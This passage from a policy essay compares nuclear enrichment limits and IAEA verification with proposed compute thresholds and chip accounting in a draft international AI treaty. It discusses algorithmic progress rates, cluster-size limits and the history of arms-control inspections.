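A treaty that stopped the race would lose much of this advantage. If MIRI's plan halted the growth of data centres and the production of faster chips, a secret stock of chips would not become outdated. Its owner could slow the wear by leaving most of the chips switched off, and could keep some as spares. Chips do not calculate more slowly as they age, so a stock that could train a forbidden model in 2026 could still train it in 2030, as long as enough of the chips worked. Inspectors would have to find the chips or wait for them to fail, which could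 take considerably longer than the few years that chips stay competitive today.

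## Whether there is a measurable line between ordinary and dangerous compute

A treaty on AI chips would have to state how much compute is too much. Nuclear inspectors can measure what share of a uranium sample is U-235, and a sample with 20 per cent or more is classed as highly enriched. Developers can count the operations in a training run nearly as exactly. But nobody knows how many operations make a model dangerous, and the compute needed to reach any given ability falls every year.

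### Where the 20 per cent line came from

Uranium's properties do not change abruptly at 20 per cent enrichment. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the figure to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had just offered to share nuclear technology with other countries, and American officials needed to decide what fuel they could safely export for research reactors. Their instructions required fuel "of less than weapons grade", but Hafstad found that nobody had officially defined weapons grade.

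Hafstad estimated that uranium enriched to less than about 5 per cent U-235 could not explode in any quantity. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, advised that uranium enriched to 10 per cent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Above that, the danger depended on the amount. Hafstad's formula for the smallest amount that could produce a one-kiloton explosion was 2 / *C*^1.7 kilograms of uranium, where *C* is the fraction of U-235. This gives 31 kilograms at 20 per cent and a little over 2 kilograms at 93 per cent. Both figures are well below Holdren's for practical bombs, because Hafstad assumed the design that would need the least uranium and a yield less than a tenth of that of the first atomic bombs.

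The 20 per cent limit was a compromise. Research reactors abroad would need only 20 to 25 per cent more U-235 than American ones, which ran on weapons-grade fuel, but making a bomb from the exported fuel would take "the utmost ingenuity". Hafstad also wanted no country to hold more than the formula allowed, but that limit soon disappeared. The core of a popular American reactor held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium, so a country could exceed 31 kilograms the first time it refuelled. The IAEA later adopted the 20 per cent limit.

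Specialists still disagree about where to draw the line for uranium. Several companies plan reactors that use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. In 2024 R. Scott Kemp and colleagues argued that a state could make a weapon from uranium at the upper end of this range, and that governments should lower the civilian limit to 10 or 12 per cent. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, replied that Kemp's group had almost completely dismissed the harm to useful reactors. According to *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, American national laboratories have described a HALEU weapon in published reports as impractical but not impossible. Yet security rules never put HALEU in the most sensitive category, however much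 of it a site holds. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, notes that two demonstration plants would use tonnes of HALEU. Hafstad's forgotten limit on quantity would be useful here.

Reactor fuel with a lower percentage of U-235 is not automatically safer, because it contains more U-238, some of which turns into plutonium in the reactor. In *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, Glaser (2006) weighed the danger from plutonium against the danger from the enriched uranium itself, and reviewed the case for using fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent to minimise the overall risk.

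The IAEA also sets the significant quantity partly for convenience. George Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) explains that the 25 kilograms for HEU is a planning figure that determines how often inspectors visit, although people often describe it as the minimum for a bomb. For LEU the figure is 75 kilograms of contained U-235, which at 4 per cent enrichment means nearly two tonnes of uranium. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, at its member states' expense.

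Governments therefore chose the exact numbers, partly because of budgets and reactor sales, but within limits that physics sets. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent won't explode, and no discovery since 1954 has changed that. Better bomb designs reduce the amount of HEU required but don't remove the need for it.

### Most of the work comes early

The enrichment process itself has no natural stopping point at 20 per cent. Engineers calculate the work in separative work units from a "value function", which assigns a number to uranium of any given enrichment:

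V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Here *x* is the share of U-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. To find the work, they add the value of the product to the value of the waste and subtract the value of the feed, multiplying each by its mass in kilograms:

SWU = *P* V(*p*) + *W* V(*t*) − *F* V(*f*)

*P*, *W* and *F* are the masses of product, waste and feed. To make one kilogram of product at 90 per cent from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with waste at 0.3 per cent, the plant needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.2 kilograms of feed, and leaves 217.2 kilograms of waste. The three values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work is therefore 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU.

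The same formula shows how much of that work a plant has already done when it reaches lower grades.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at that grade to make 1 kg at 90 per cent | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 27.1 kg | 143 SWU | 74 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4.6 kg | 177 SWU | 92 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 kg | 189 SWU | 98 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100 per cent |

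The table assumes that the plant returns its leftovers to the start once they are down to the natural grade. If it depletes them to 0.3 per cent instead, the first row falls to about two thirds, which is consistent with Holdren's figure that 70 per cent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 5 per cent enrichment.

Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are U-235. An enrichment plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 per cent U-235, another 140 to reach 20 per cent, and only 27 more to reach 90 per cent. Ordinary reactor fuel is roughly three quarters of the way to bomb material, and uranium at 60 per cent, which Iran has stockpiled, is nearly all the way.

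The 20 per cent limit on uranium enrichment is encouraging for people who want a limit on AI training, since it shows that a treaty can draw a workable line across a continuous process. The line works for inspectors because uranium below it is hard to use in a bomb, even though nothing changes suddenly at 20 per cent.

### Limits on training compute

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models above 10^26 FLOP, counting compute used for later adjustments as well as the original training. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, also used 10^26 FLOP. Developers above these thresholds must take steps such as assessing risks, publishing safety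 plans or reporting serious incidents, but they can continue training. If legislators set such a threshold too low, the main harm is unnecessary paperwork.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, uses the same unit but sets much lower thresholds. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that this year's largest training runs use around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 times the proposed limit. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the leading models in 2025 on a modest budget, exceeded that limit, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

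Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute by mid-2025, and the developers of many had published the weights. The draft would let people keep using these models because nobody can take them back. It would prohibit further training of them above 10^23 FLOP, to stop developers from turning an old model into a much more capable one.

Chips outside monitored sites would also be limited to 16 H100-equivalents per cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size, if run efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone could therefore do small training runs in private, but a forbidden run on one unmonitored cluster would be impractically slow.

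Counting operations takes some care because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The draft counts either the total operations or the equivalent number at standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't get around the limit by changing the number format.

The harder problem is that two training runs of 10^24 FLOP can produce very different models, whereas one kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium is as useful to a bomb-maker as another. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, yet does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model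 it copied for 3 per cent of the training compute. A limit on the small model's training compute would not count the compute used to train the larger model.

Developers can also improve a trained model's answers by letting it work on them for longer, which takes more compute but no further training.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and testing afterwards would be too late for a treaty meant to prevent the model from existing. They limit FLOP instead because officials can define and measure it, and they set the limit low because they don't know where the danger begins. This is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but the treaty would ban many harmless models, and governments that doubted the danger would see little reason to accept it.

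### How quickly the line moves

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that better methods cut this to a third each year. After three years it would take 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A government that had set a limit of 10^25 FLOP to prevent such training would then be allowing it.

The factor of three in Scher and colleagues' draft comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Recent estimates vary widely. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*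 finds a factor of only about 1.6 if the data and model size stay the same.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Estimate from | 10^26 FLOP becomes, after three years | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 years |
| 3 times | the 2024 study, used by Scher and colleagues | 4 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10^23 | 2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, upper figure | 5 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

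Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach's figure excludes improvements in training data, while MIRI's includes them, along with the extra training that developers do after the main run. The broader measure is more relevant to a treaty, because a model is no less dangerous if its abilities come from better data. The rest comes from poor evidence. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models from companies with different methods. Ho thinks one of his own earlier estimates could be far too high for that reason. Tenfold a year is the best single figure available, but a treaty should be designed to work even if that figure is wrong.

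A treaty might also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. By Ho's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few good methods on ever larger runs, and a cap on the size of runs would cut off that source of gains. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models depend on extending the trend by five more orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains that, and a limit on chips would do little to stop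 data from improving.

The amount of compute needed could also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2. If a similar invention came after a treaty took effect, officials might not learn of it until someone had used it.

The draft lets its technical body lower the limits, and in an emergency the director-general could lower them immediately for 30 days. Lowering the limits works only for a while. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^22 in four years, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train it in about a week. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop would take a little over eight years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that compute limits would probably become unworkable at some point if algorithms kept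 improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card was enough.

The treaty in the MIRI draft would therefore fail within a few years without its ban on some research, if any of the higher estimates in the table is right. Nuclear safeguards never depended on stopping physicists from making discoveries. A better enrichment method, such as lasers, may make HEU easier to produce, but it doesn't let anyone build a bomb from reactor fuel. Toner imagines a world where bombs need ever less uranium. If the amount needed fell tenfold each year, the IAEA's 25 kilograms would become 25 grams in three years.

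Legislators who only want to supervise the leading developers have the opposite problem, because their threshold has to rise over time or it will eventually cover ordinary models. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the largest runs now exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's order. Since a threshold meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability has to fall, a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, although people often discuss "the compute threshold" as if it could.

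### Falling prices are a different thing

News reports about AI becoming cheaper usually refer to the price of using a model, which can fall without any change in the compute needed to train one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given score on a set of tests had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a model could score 75 per cent on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

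Those are prices, so they depend on competition and profit margins as well as technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, attributes it to a combination of market forces, better chips and better algorithms. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an estimate that removes the effect of better chips. It implies that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates based on training and arrives at about 2.5-fold a year.

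None of these numbers affects the calculation about training limits, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP involves the same amount of computation whatever the chips cost. Cheaper chips do weaken another part of the MIRI draft, the assumption that few private citizens can afford 16 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that continued, 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $70,000 in 2030, and many more people would own enough to reach the limit.

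### How research reactors gave up bomb-grade fuel

Non-proliferation is easier if people can have the benefits of a technology without its dangerous form. Most nuclear power stations never needed highly enriched uranium. Research reactors, which scientists use to test materials and make medical isotopes, came to depend on it through a policy mistake.

In 1958, four years after Hafstad's memorandum, the United States dropped the 20 per cent limit and began exporting weapons-grade uranium. HEU quickly became the standard fuel for American-supplied reactors, and most of those already running on LEU switched to it. Brown and Glaser report that the United States exported almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 alone. By 1978 the total had reached nearly 18 tonnes, enough for several hundred bombs by the IAEA's planning figure.

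That year the US government started a programme to reverse the change. Engineers could not just switch to a less enriched version of the same fuel, because a reactor still needed enough U-235 to keep its chain reaction going. If 20 per cent fuel needs up to a quarter more U-235, as Hafstad estimated, a reactor that had used 93 per cent fuel would have to hold between five and six times as much uranium. The existing cores had no room for it, so engineers had to develop fuels that packed more uranium into the same space, test them for years and then redesign each reactor's core.

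By the US government's count, more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants worldwide have since switched to LEU or closed. The work has been slow. In 2016, Brown and Glaser gave 2035 as the planned date for ending civilian use of HEU, 57 years after the programme began. Medical isotope production was among the hardest uses to convert, although Moore, Banuelos and Gray report significant progress there too. Decades into the programme, the US Department of Energy was still seeking a licence to export uranium enriched to 93.35 per cent. *Declaration of Laura S. H. Holgate* records that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that campaigns to reduce such stocks, asked to intervene in the case.

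Navies are the main exception. Highly enriched fuel makes it easier to build a reactor compact enough for a submarine, where space is scarce (Atomic Insights, *Does "highly" enriched uranium make it easier to build more compact reactors?*). The fuel can also last for decades without refuelling. American and British submarines use weapons-grade uranium for these reasons. France runs its submarines on LEU, so a navy can do without HEU if it accepts more frequent refuelling or a larger reactor. In 2016 the United States announced a study of whether its ships could switch, but it has not converted them.

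Research reactors could be converted to low-enriched uranium because their owners wanted neutrons, which it could supply with tolerable drawbacks. Powerful customers that wanted the last bit of performance, such as the navies, kept using highly enriched uranium.

### Whether ordinary AI can do without the dangerous form

No chip on the market corresponds to low-enriched uranium. A bank that runs a chatbot and a company that trains a leading model can use identical Nvidia chips in identical data centres. The bank needs fewer of them, but a large cloud company may need as many to answer its customers' questions as a developer needs for training. To separate ordinary from dangerous compute, people have therefore proposed limits on how owners arrange their chips or what they use them for.

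The simplest line is a limit on cluster size. Under a limit of 16 H100s, small businesses and universities would keep their own machines, and anyone who needed more chips could rent them in a monitored data centre. Many already rent, so the cost might be modest. However, the limit separates users by size, which is only loosely related to whether their uses are dangerous. A company that wanted to run one copy of a leading model on its own premises could need a few dozen chips, and would have to accept monitoring even if it never trained anything.

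The limit is also low enough to be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. They still set the limit at 16 because a higher number would allow more private training.

A group could also divide its work among many legal clusters. One cluster of 16 H100s would need 200 years to do 10^26 operations, but 800 such clusters could do it in three months if they shared the work perfectly. Their chips would cost about $400 million at 2025 prices. Clusters linked over the internet would lose time exchanging results, so the group would need more than 800. The draft forbids such networks, but officials would have to find them first. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would limit the size of the model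 each could hold. Internet companies could also look for the unusual traffic such a project would create, although a skilled group might disguise it.

Chips joined by slow links are the closest equivalent in compute to low-enriched uranium. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues suggest that a data centre with slow cables could still serve customers but could not train a large model in a reasonable time. Inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's data, which makes limiting cable speed more attractive than most alternatives.

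But the separation is weaker than the one between LEU and HEU. To turn LEU into bomb parts, a country needs an enrichment plant and, by the IAEA's estimate, 3 to 12 months. To undo the limit, a data-centre owner would need faster networking equipment and people to install it. Slow links would also hurt legitimate customers, because companies often run their largest models on dozens of tightly connected chips. And the difference between training and running models is shrinking. Developers now do a good deal of training by having a model attempt many problems and strengthening whatever worked. Most of that computation is running the model, so much of it can proceed over slow links.

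Governments could instead restrict how the hardware is used. Under the MIRI draft, people could run existing models, and the technical body could approve exceptions for new ones in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. This is the most promising of the three approaches, since most businesses want to use AI and don't need to train a large general-purpose model. But a company limited to the models of 2026 would miss the improvements that new models bring for as long as the treaty lasted. That is a much larger sacrifice than reactor operators made, because a converted reactor does roughly what it did before.

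Armed forces would probably ask for an exception like the one navies have for HEU. The draft already allows foreign inspectors to have less physical access at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring to compensate. A submarine reactor holds a known amount of uranium, and its owner can't use it to enrich more. A military data centre with enough chips could train a forbidden model, so exempting it would be much more dangerous than exempting a reactor.

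A limit on training also assumes that running the permitted models is safe. Scher and colleagues thought so in 2025, when existing systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that this would change once models could automate AI research, because the models could find better algorithms that make a training limit obsolete. AI companies now report that their own models speed up their research. Tadepalli models what would happen if that feedback continued with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Progress accelerates without limit only if AI systems take over new research tasks fast enough and also do more research with each unit of compute. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the simulations leave out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which a treaty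 would restrict. The result still shows why a ban on large training runs may not be enough. If running a permitted model can produce the research that the treaty forbids, inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, which they could not learn by counting FLOP.

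## How nuclear material is verified, and what inspectors have missed

As far as anyone knows, nuclear inspectors have done their job well at the plants governments told them about. Their serious failures involved plants they did not know existed.

### Inside a declared enrichment plant

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material they hold. They must send the IAEA a preliminary design for any new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide, explains that inspectors may visit before the builders pour any concrete. Later, inspectors walk through the building with detailed plans and look for anything the plans don't show. An operator could use an extra valve, for example, to feed in undeclared uranium or to draw off uranium enriched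 beyond the declared limit.

Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts for each "material balance area", a part of the site where it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Inspectors check this sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between the uranium in a plant's records and the uranium inspectors measure is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and some uranium sticks to the insides of pipes. Inspectors work out whether measurement error could explain the gap, and whether the gap is in the same direction year after year, which might mean that someone is removing a little at a time. They calculate it for U-235 as well as for all uranium. At some plants they also compare the separative work needed to produce the declared output with the work the plant could have done, since unexplained spare capacity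 might have been used for secret production.

The uranium enters and leaves the plant as uranium hexafluoride in large steel cylinders. The IAEA aims to have every cylinder available for checking, and to check at least 20 per cent of the flow, chosen at random. In one arrangement, the operator logs each cylinder within about a day, in a record it cannot take back, and then holds the cylinder for a fixed time in case inspectors come. Inspectors may weigh the cylinder on the operator's scale, after testing the scale with weights that the IAEA keeps under seal at the plant. A quick reading with a handheld radiation detector would expose an empty or substituted cylinder. Finding a small loss from each of many cylinders takes more precise measurement, so inspectors send samples from a few of them to a laboratory. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion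 of the most sensitive material.

After measuring a cylinder, inspectors can seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not have to measure the contents again. Cameras in tamper-proof housings can record the stations where workers connect cylinders to the plant.

Centrifuge halls are harder to inspect because operators keep the design of their machines secret. Inspectors can enter at short notice, but they follow agreed routes, and the operator may put curtains in front of sensitive equipment. Inspectors need to see the pipes to tell whether anyone has rearranged the cascades to make HEU. They also hold detectors against the pipes to measure the enrichment of the gas inside. Since 1996 they have wiped surfaces in the halls with cloths and had laboratories examine the dust for HEU particles.

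A large plant needs these extra checks because its accounts cannot be accurate enough. For example, a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year that makes 5 per cent fuel and leaves waste at 0.3 per cent would use about 6,400 tonnes of natural uranium a year, by the formula for separative work. That uranium contains 45 tonnes of U-235. A significant quantity of LEU, 75 kilograms of U-235, is less than 0.2 per cent of that, so a measurement error of 0.2 per cent over the year could hide enough LEU to make a bomb after further enrichment.

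Inspectors also have to notice a diversion in time, so the IAEA plans its visits around how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon. Baker gives the usual intervals as one, three or twelve months, with a one-month goal for HEU and separated plutonium. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn HEU in a pure chemical compound into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks, so even a monthly visit could come too late.

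Modern centrifuges give inspectors less time to detect a diversion. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, at Princeton University, considered a plant of 4 million SWU whose operator rearranged one eighth of it to make weapons-grade uranium. If the operator had saved ten days' output of 5 per cent fuel and kept the rest of the plant running, it could produce 17 significant quantities a month. Goldston and colleagues recommend unattended instruments that could raise the alarm quickly.

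### Which checks depend on uranium itself

Design checks, ledgers, seals, serial numbers and cameras would work for many kinds of valuable goods, but a material balance works only for something that does not vanish or multiply. Uranium in an enrichment plant meets this condition almost perfectly, because enrichment changes the proportions of the isotopes without destroying any atoms.

The detectors depend on radioactivity. U-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so an inspector can estimate enrichment through the wall of a pipe or cylinder. Laboratories can measure enrichment more precisely with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by weight and does not rely on radioactivity.

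Swabs can reveal past enrichment because leaked uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles, which settle on floors and equipment. Each particle keeps the enrichment of the gas it came from. An operator who made HEU for a week and then restored the plant would have to remove practically every trace to hide it, even if the records were falsified. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

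### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear sites. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, the Iraqi government secretly set out to enrich uranium. Its engineers relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for its first uranium bomb. Large magnets bend a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter U-235 atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The method uses so much electricity that other countries had given it up, and few officials were looking for it. Iraq also worked on centrifuges, with help from German specialists.

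Part of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They checked the declared buildings and found the declared material where it should have been. The secret work went on in buildings next door, which they had no routine right to enter.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to try to make a single bomb quickly, using HEU from research reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors might well have found the fuel missing at their next visit, but by then Iraq could have made substantial progress toward a weapon. Iraq never carried out the plan. According to Baker, bombing by the American-led coalition accidentally destroyed other equipment that Iraq needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

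Other governments learned the size of the programme only after Iraq had lost the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to inspect anywhere in the country. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the separation equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had not made enough HEU for a bomb, but its secret plants might have produced enough within a few years.

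Iraq's safeguards agreement followed a model that diplomats had negotiated around 1970, mainly to check declared material. Baker collects several explanations for why the diplomats left out secret plants. They thought that most countries could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, and that national intelligence agencies would notice and report any that tried. Governments would not have accepted inspectors who could go anywhere, and the IAEA had no good way to find hidden plants. Specialists who offer these explanations cite little evidence for them, but the limits of the agreements are clear. A state did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before bringing uranium into it, so an undeclared, half-built plant was not necessarily a violation.

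In Iraq, the intelligence agencies missed most of the programme too.

### Looking for plants that nobody has declared

The IAEA first made more use of its existing powers by asking for designs earlier and taking environmental samples. For wider access, it needed the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site, including neighbouring buildings like those Iraq had kept inspectors out of. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the site.

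The protocol also lets the IAEA ask to take samples anywhere in the country, but this falls short of a right to search. Inspectors must take samples first, and may look around with detectors only if the results do not resolve the question. A state can say it is unable to admit them, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring site or in some other way. Under the older agreements alone, the IAEA can demand a "special inspection", but by custom it does so only when it already has credible evidence of a violation.

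Inspectors still need to know where to go, since a centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. The IAEA studies satellite photographs and looks for contradictions in what governments tell it. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the bombed building had very likely been a reactor.

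The IAEA has no spies, and its budget for verification in 2022 was only about $150 million. It depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker found four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and its ordinary procedures were not the main thing that led to any of those investigations. Tips were the main or only reason in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, the inspectors had special powers following the war.

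This dependence has drawbacks. Governments share intelligence only when they choose to, and Western agencies told the IAEA about the Syrian reactor only after Israel had destroyed it. Tips can also be false. In March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion of Iraq, the IAEA reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The agency can check an accusation with its own samples and measurements, which gives its findings more weight with governments that distrust the accuser.

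Even with the protocol, inspectors often cannot rule out a secret plant. For 2021, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 of the 132 countries that had both agreements, according to Hiroshima for Peace. It was still evaluating whether the other 60 had undeclared material or activities. For 45 countries without the protocol, it could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

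### How much the record proves

Baker's 2023 review looked for serious violations that each verification system had caught or missed. It also covered the International Monitoring System, a network of about 300 stations that record shock waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests.

| System | Known serious attempts to cheat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Older safeguards agreements, declared sites | No state removed a significant quantity | Nothing for inspectors to miss |
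| Older safeguards agreements, secret sites | Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria | The IAEA failed to notice the facilities |
| Older agreements with the Additional Protocol | Iran | Inspectors found traces of undeclared activity |
| INF, START I and New START | One banned Russian missile | The United States detected it |
| International Monitoring System | No clear violation of a test ban | Stations detected all six North Korean tests |

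The finding about declared sites covers about 50 years and dozens of countries. Baker bases it on a wide range of published material, which records no such diversion apart from tiny amounts in places such as Yugoslavia and South Korea. Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none acquired them before leaving it. The most advanced of these programmes usually relied on secret facilities, which were slow and expensive to build. This reliance suggests that their governments expected inspectors to notice if they diverted material from declared sites, and it is better evidence for safeguards than the lack of diversions alone.

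There is much less evidence of how well the Additional Protocol works. One known case cannot show how reliable it is, since a system that caught only half of all cheats would have an even chance of catching the first. Accepting the protocol is also voluntary, and a government with a secret plant has good reason to refuse. The protocol's clean record may therefore be due as much to which countries signed it as to inspectors' ability to find violations.

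Some violations may also remain secret, though Baker thinks there are probably few, because a government that has built a bomb usually wants its enemies to know, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. But South Africa, which was outside the treaty at the time, built six bombs and announced this only in 1993, after dismantling them. Governments also have less reason to reveal programmes that stopped before producing a weapon, since these deter nobody.

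### Counting missiles

The IAEA does not inspect any country's nuclear arsenal. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states it checks only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, as NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's weapons themselves.

The first US-Soviet agreements to limit nuclear arms, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification because the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) introduced inspections, including teams of 30 monitors who lived beside the factories and watched their gates. START I extended inspections to long-range missiles.

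Inspectors checked the other side's declared missiles mostly by counting them and measuring them with tape measures. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the hosts opened the front of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count the shapes underneath without learning how the warheads worked. The treaty allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year and 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). New START dropped the permanent teams at factory gates, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

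These treaties never limited HEU or plutonium, and inspectors did not measure either. A country could dismantle a warhead and keep the material. Inspectors also visited only declared sites, and left the search for hidden missiles to satellites and spies. Hidden missiles were easier to find than a centrifuge plant, because missiles are large and a new type needs test flights that foreign radar can track.

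The two countries eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under the INF treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Baker notes that the accusation came about five years after Russia began developing the missile, but considers American monitoring adequate because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of them by 2019. Russia kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty that year.

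None of these treaties is now in force. START I expired in 2009. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. That period has passed, and the United States and Russia have not agreed on a successor. On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), although Xi's remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

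## How AI chips and their use could be verified

To check a treaty on compute, inspectors would have to find out how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are computing. Nuclear practice helps a good deal with counting and locating chips, since inspectors have long experience of tracking valuable objects. It helps much less with finding out what the chips compute because, as Baker points out, nuclear inspectors have never had to judge, from partial access to hardware and source code, whether a computer was doing something forbidden.

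### Keeping accounts of chips

Baker's 2023 review describes a scheme for chip accounting that takes most of its methods from nuclear treaties. Each government would give an international body the number, locations and identifying numbers of its advanced AI chips. It would do the same for the machines that make chips. Owners could keep the chips only in factories, warehouses, data centres and disposal plants, except during short journeys between them. A rack of chips anywhere else would be a violation, whatever the owner said it was for.

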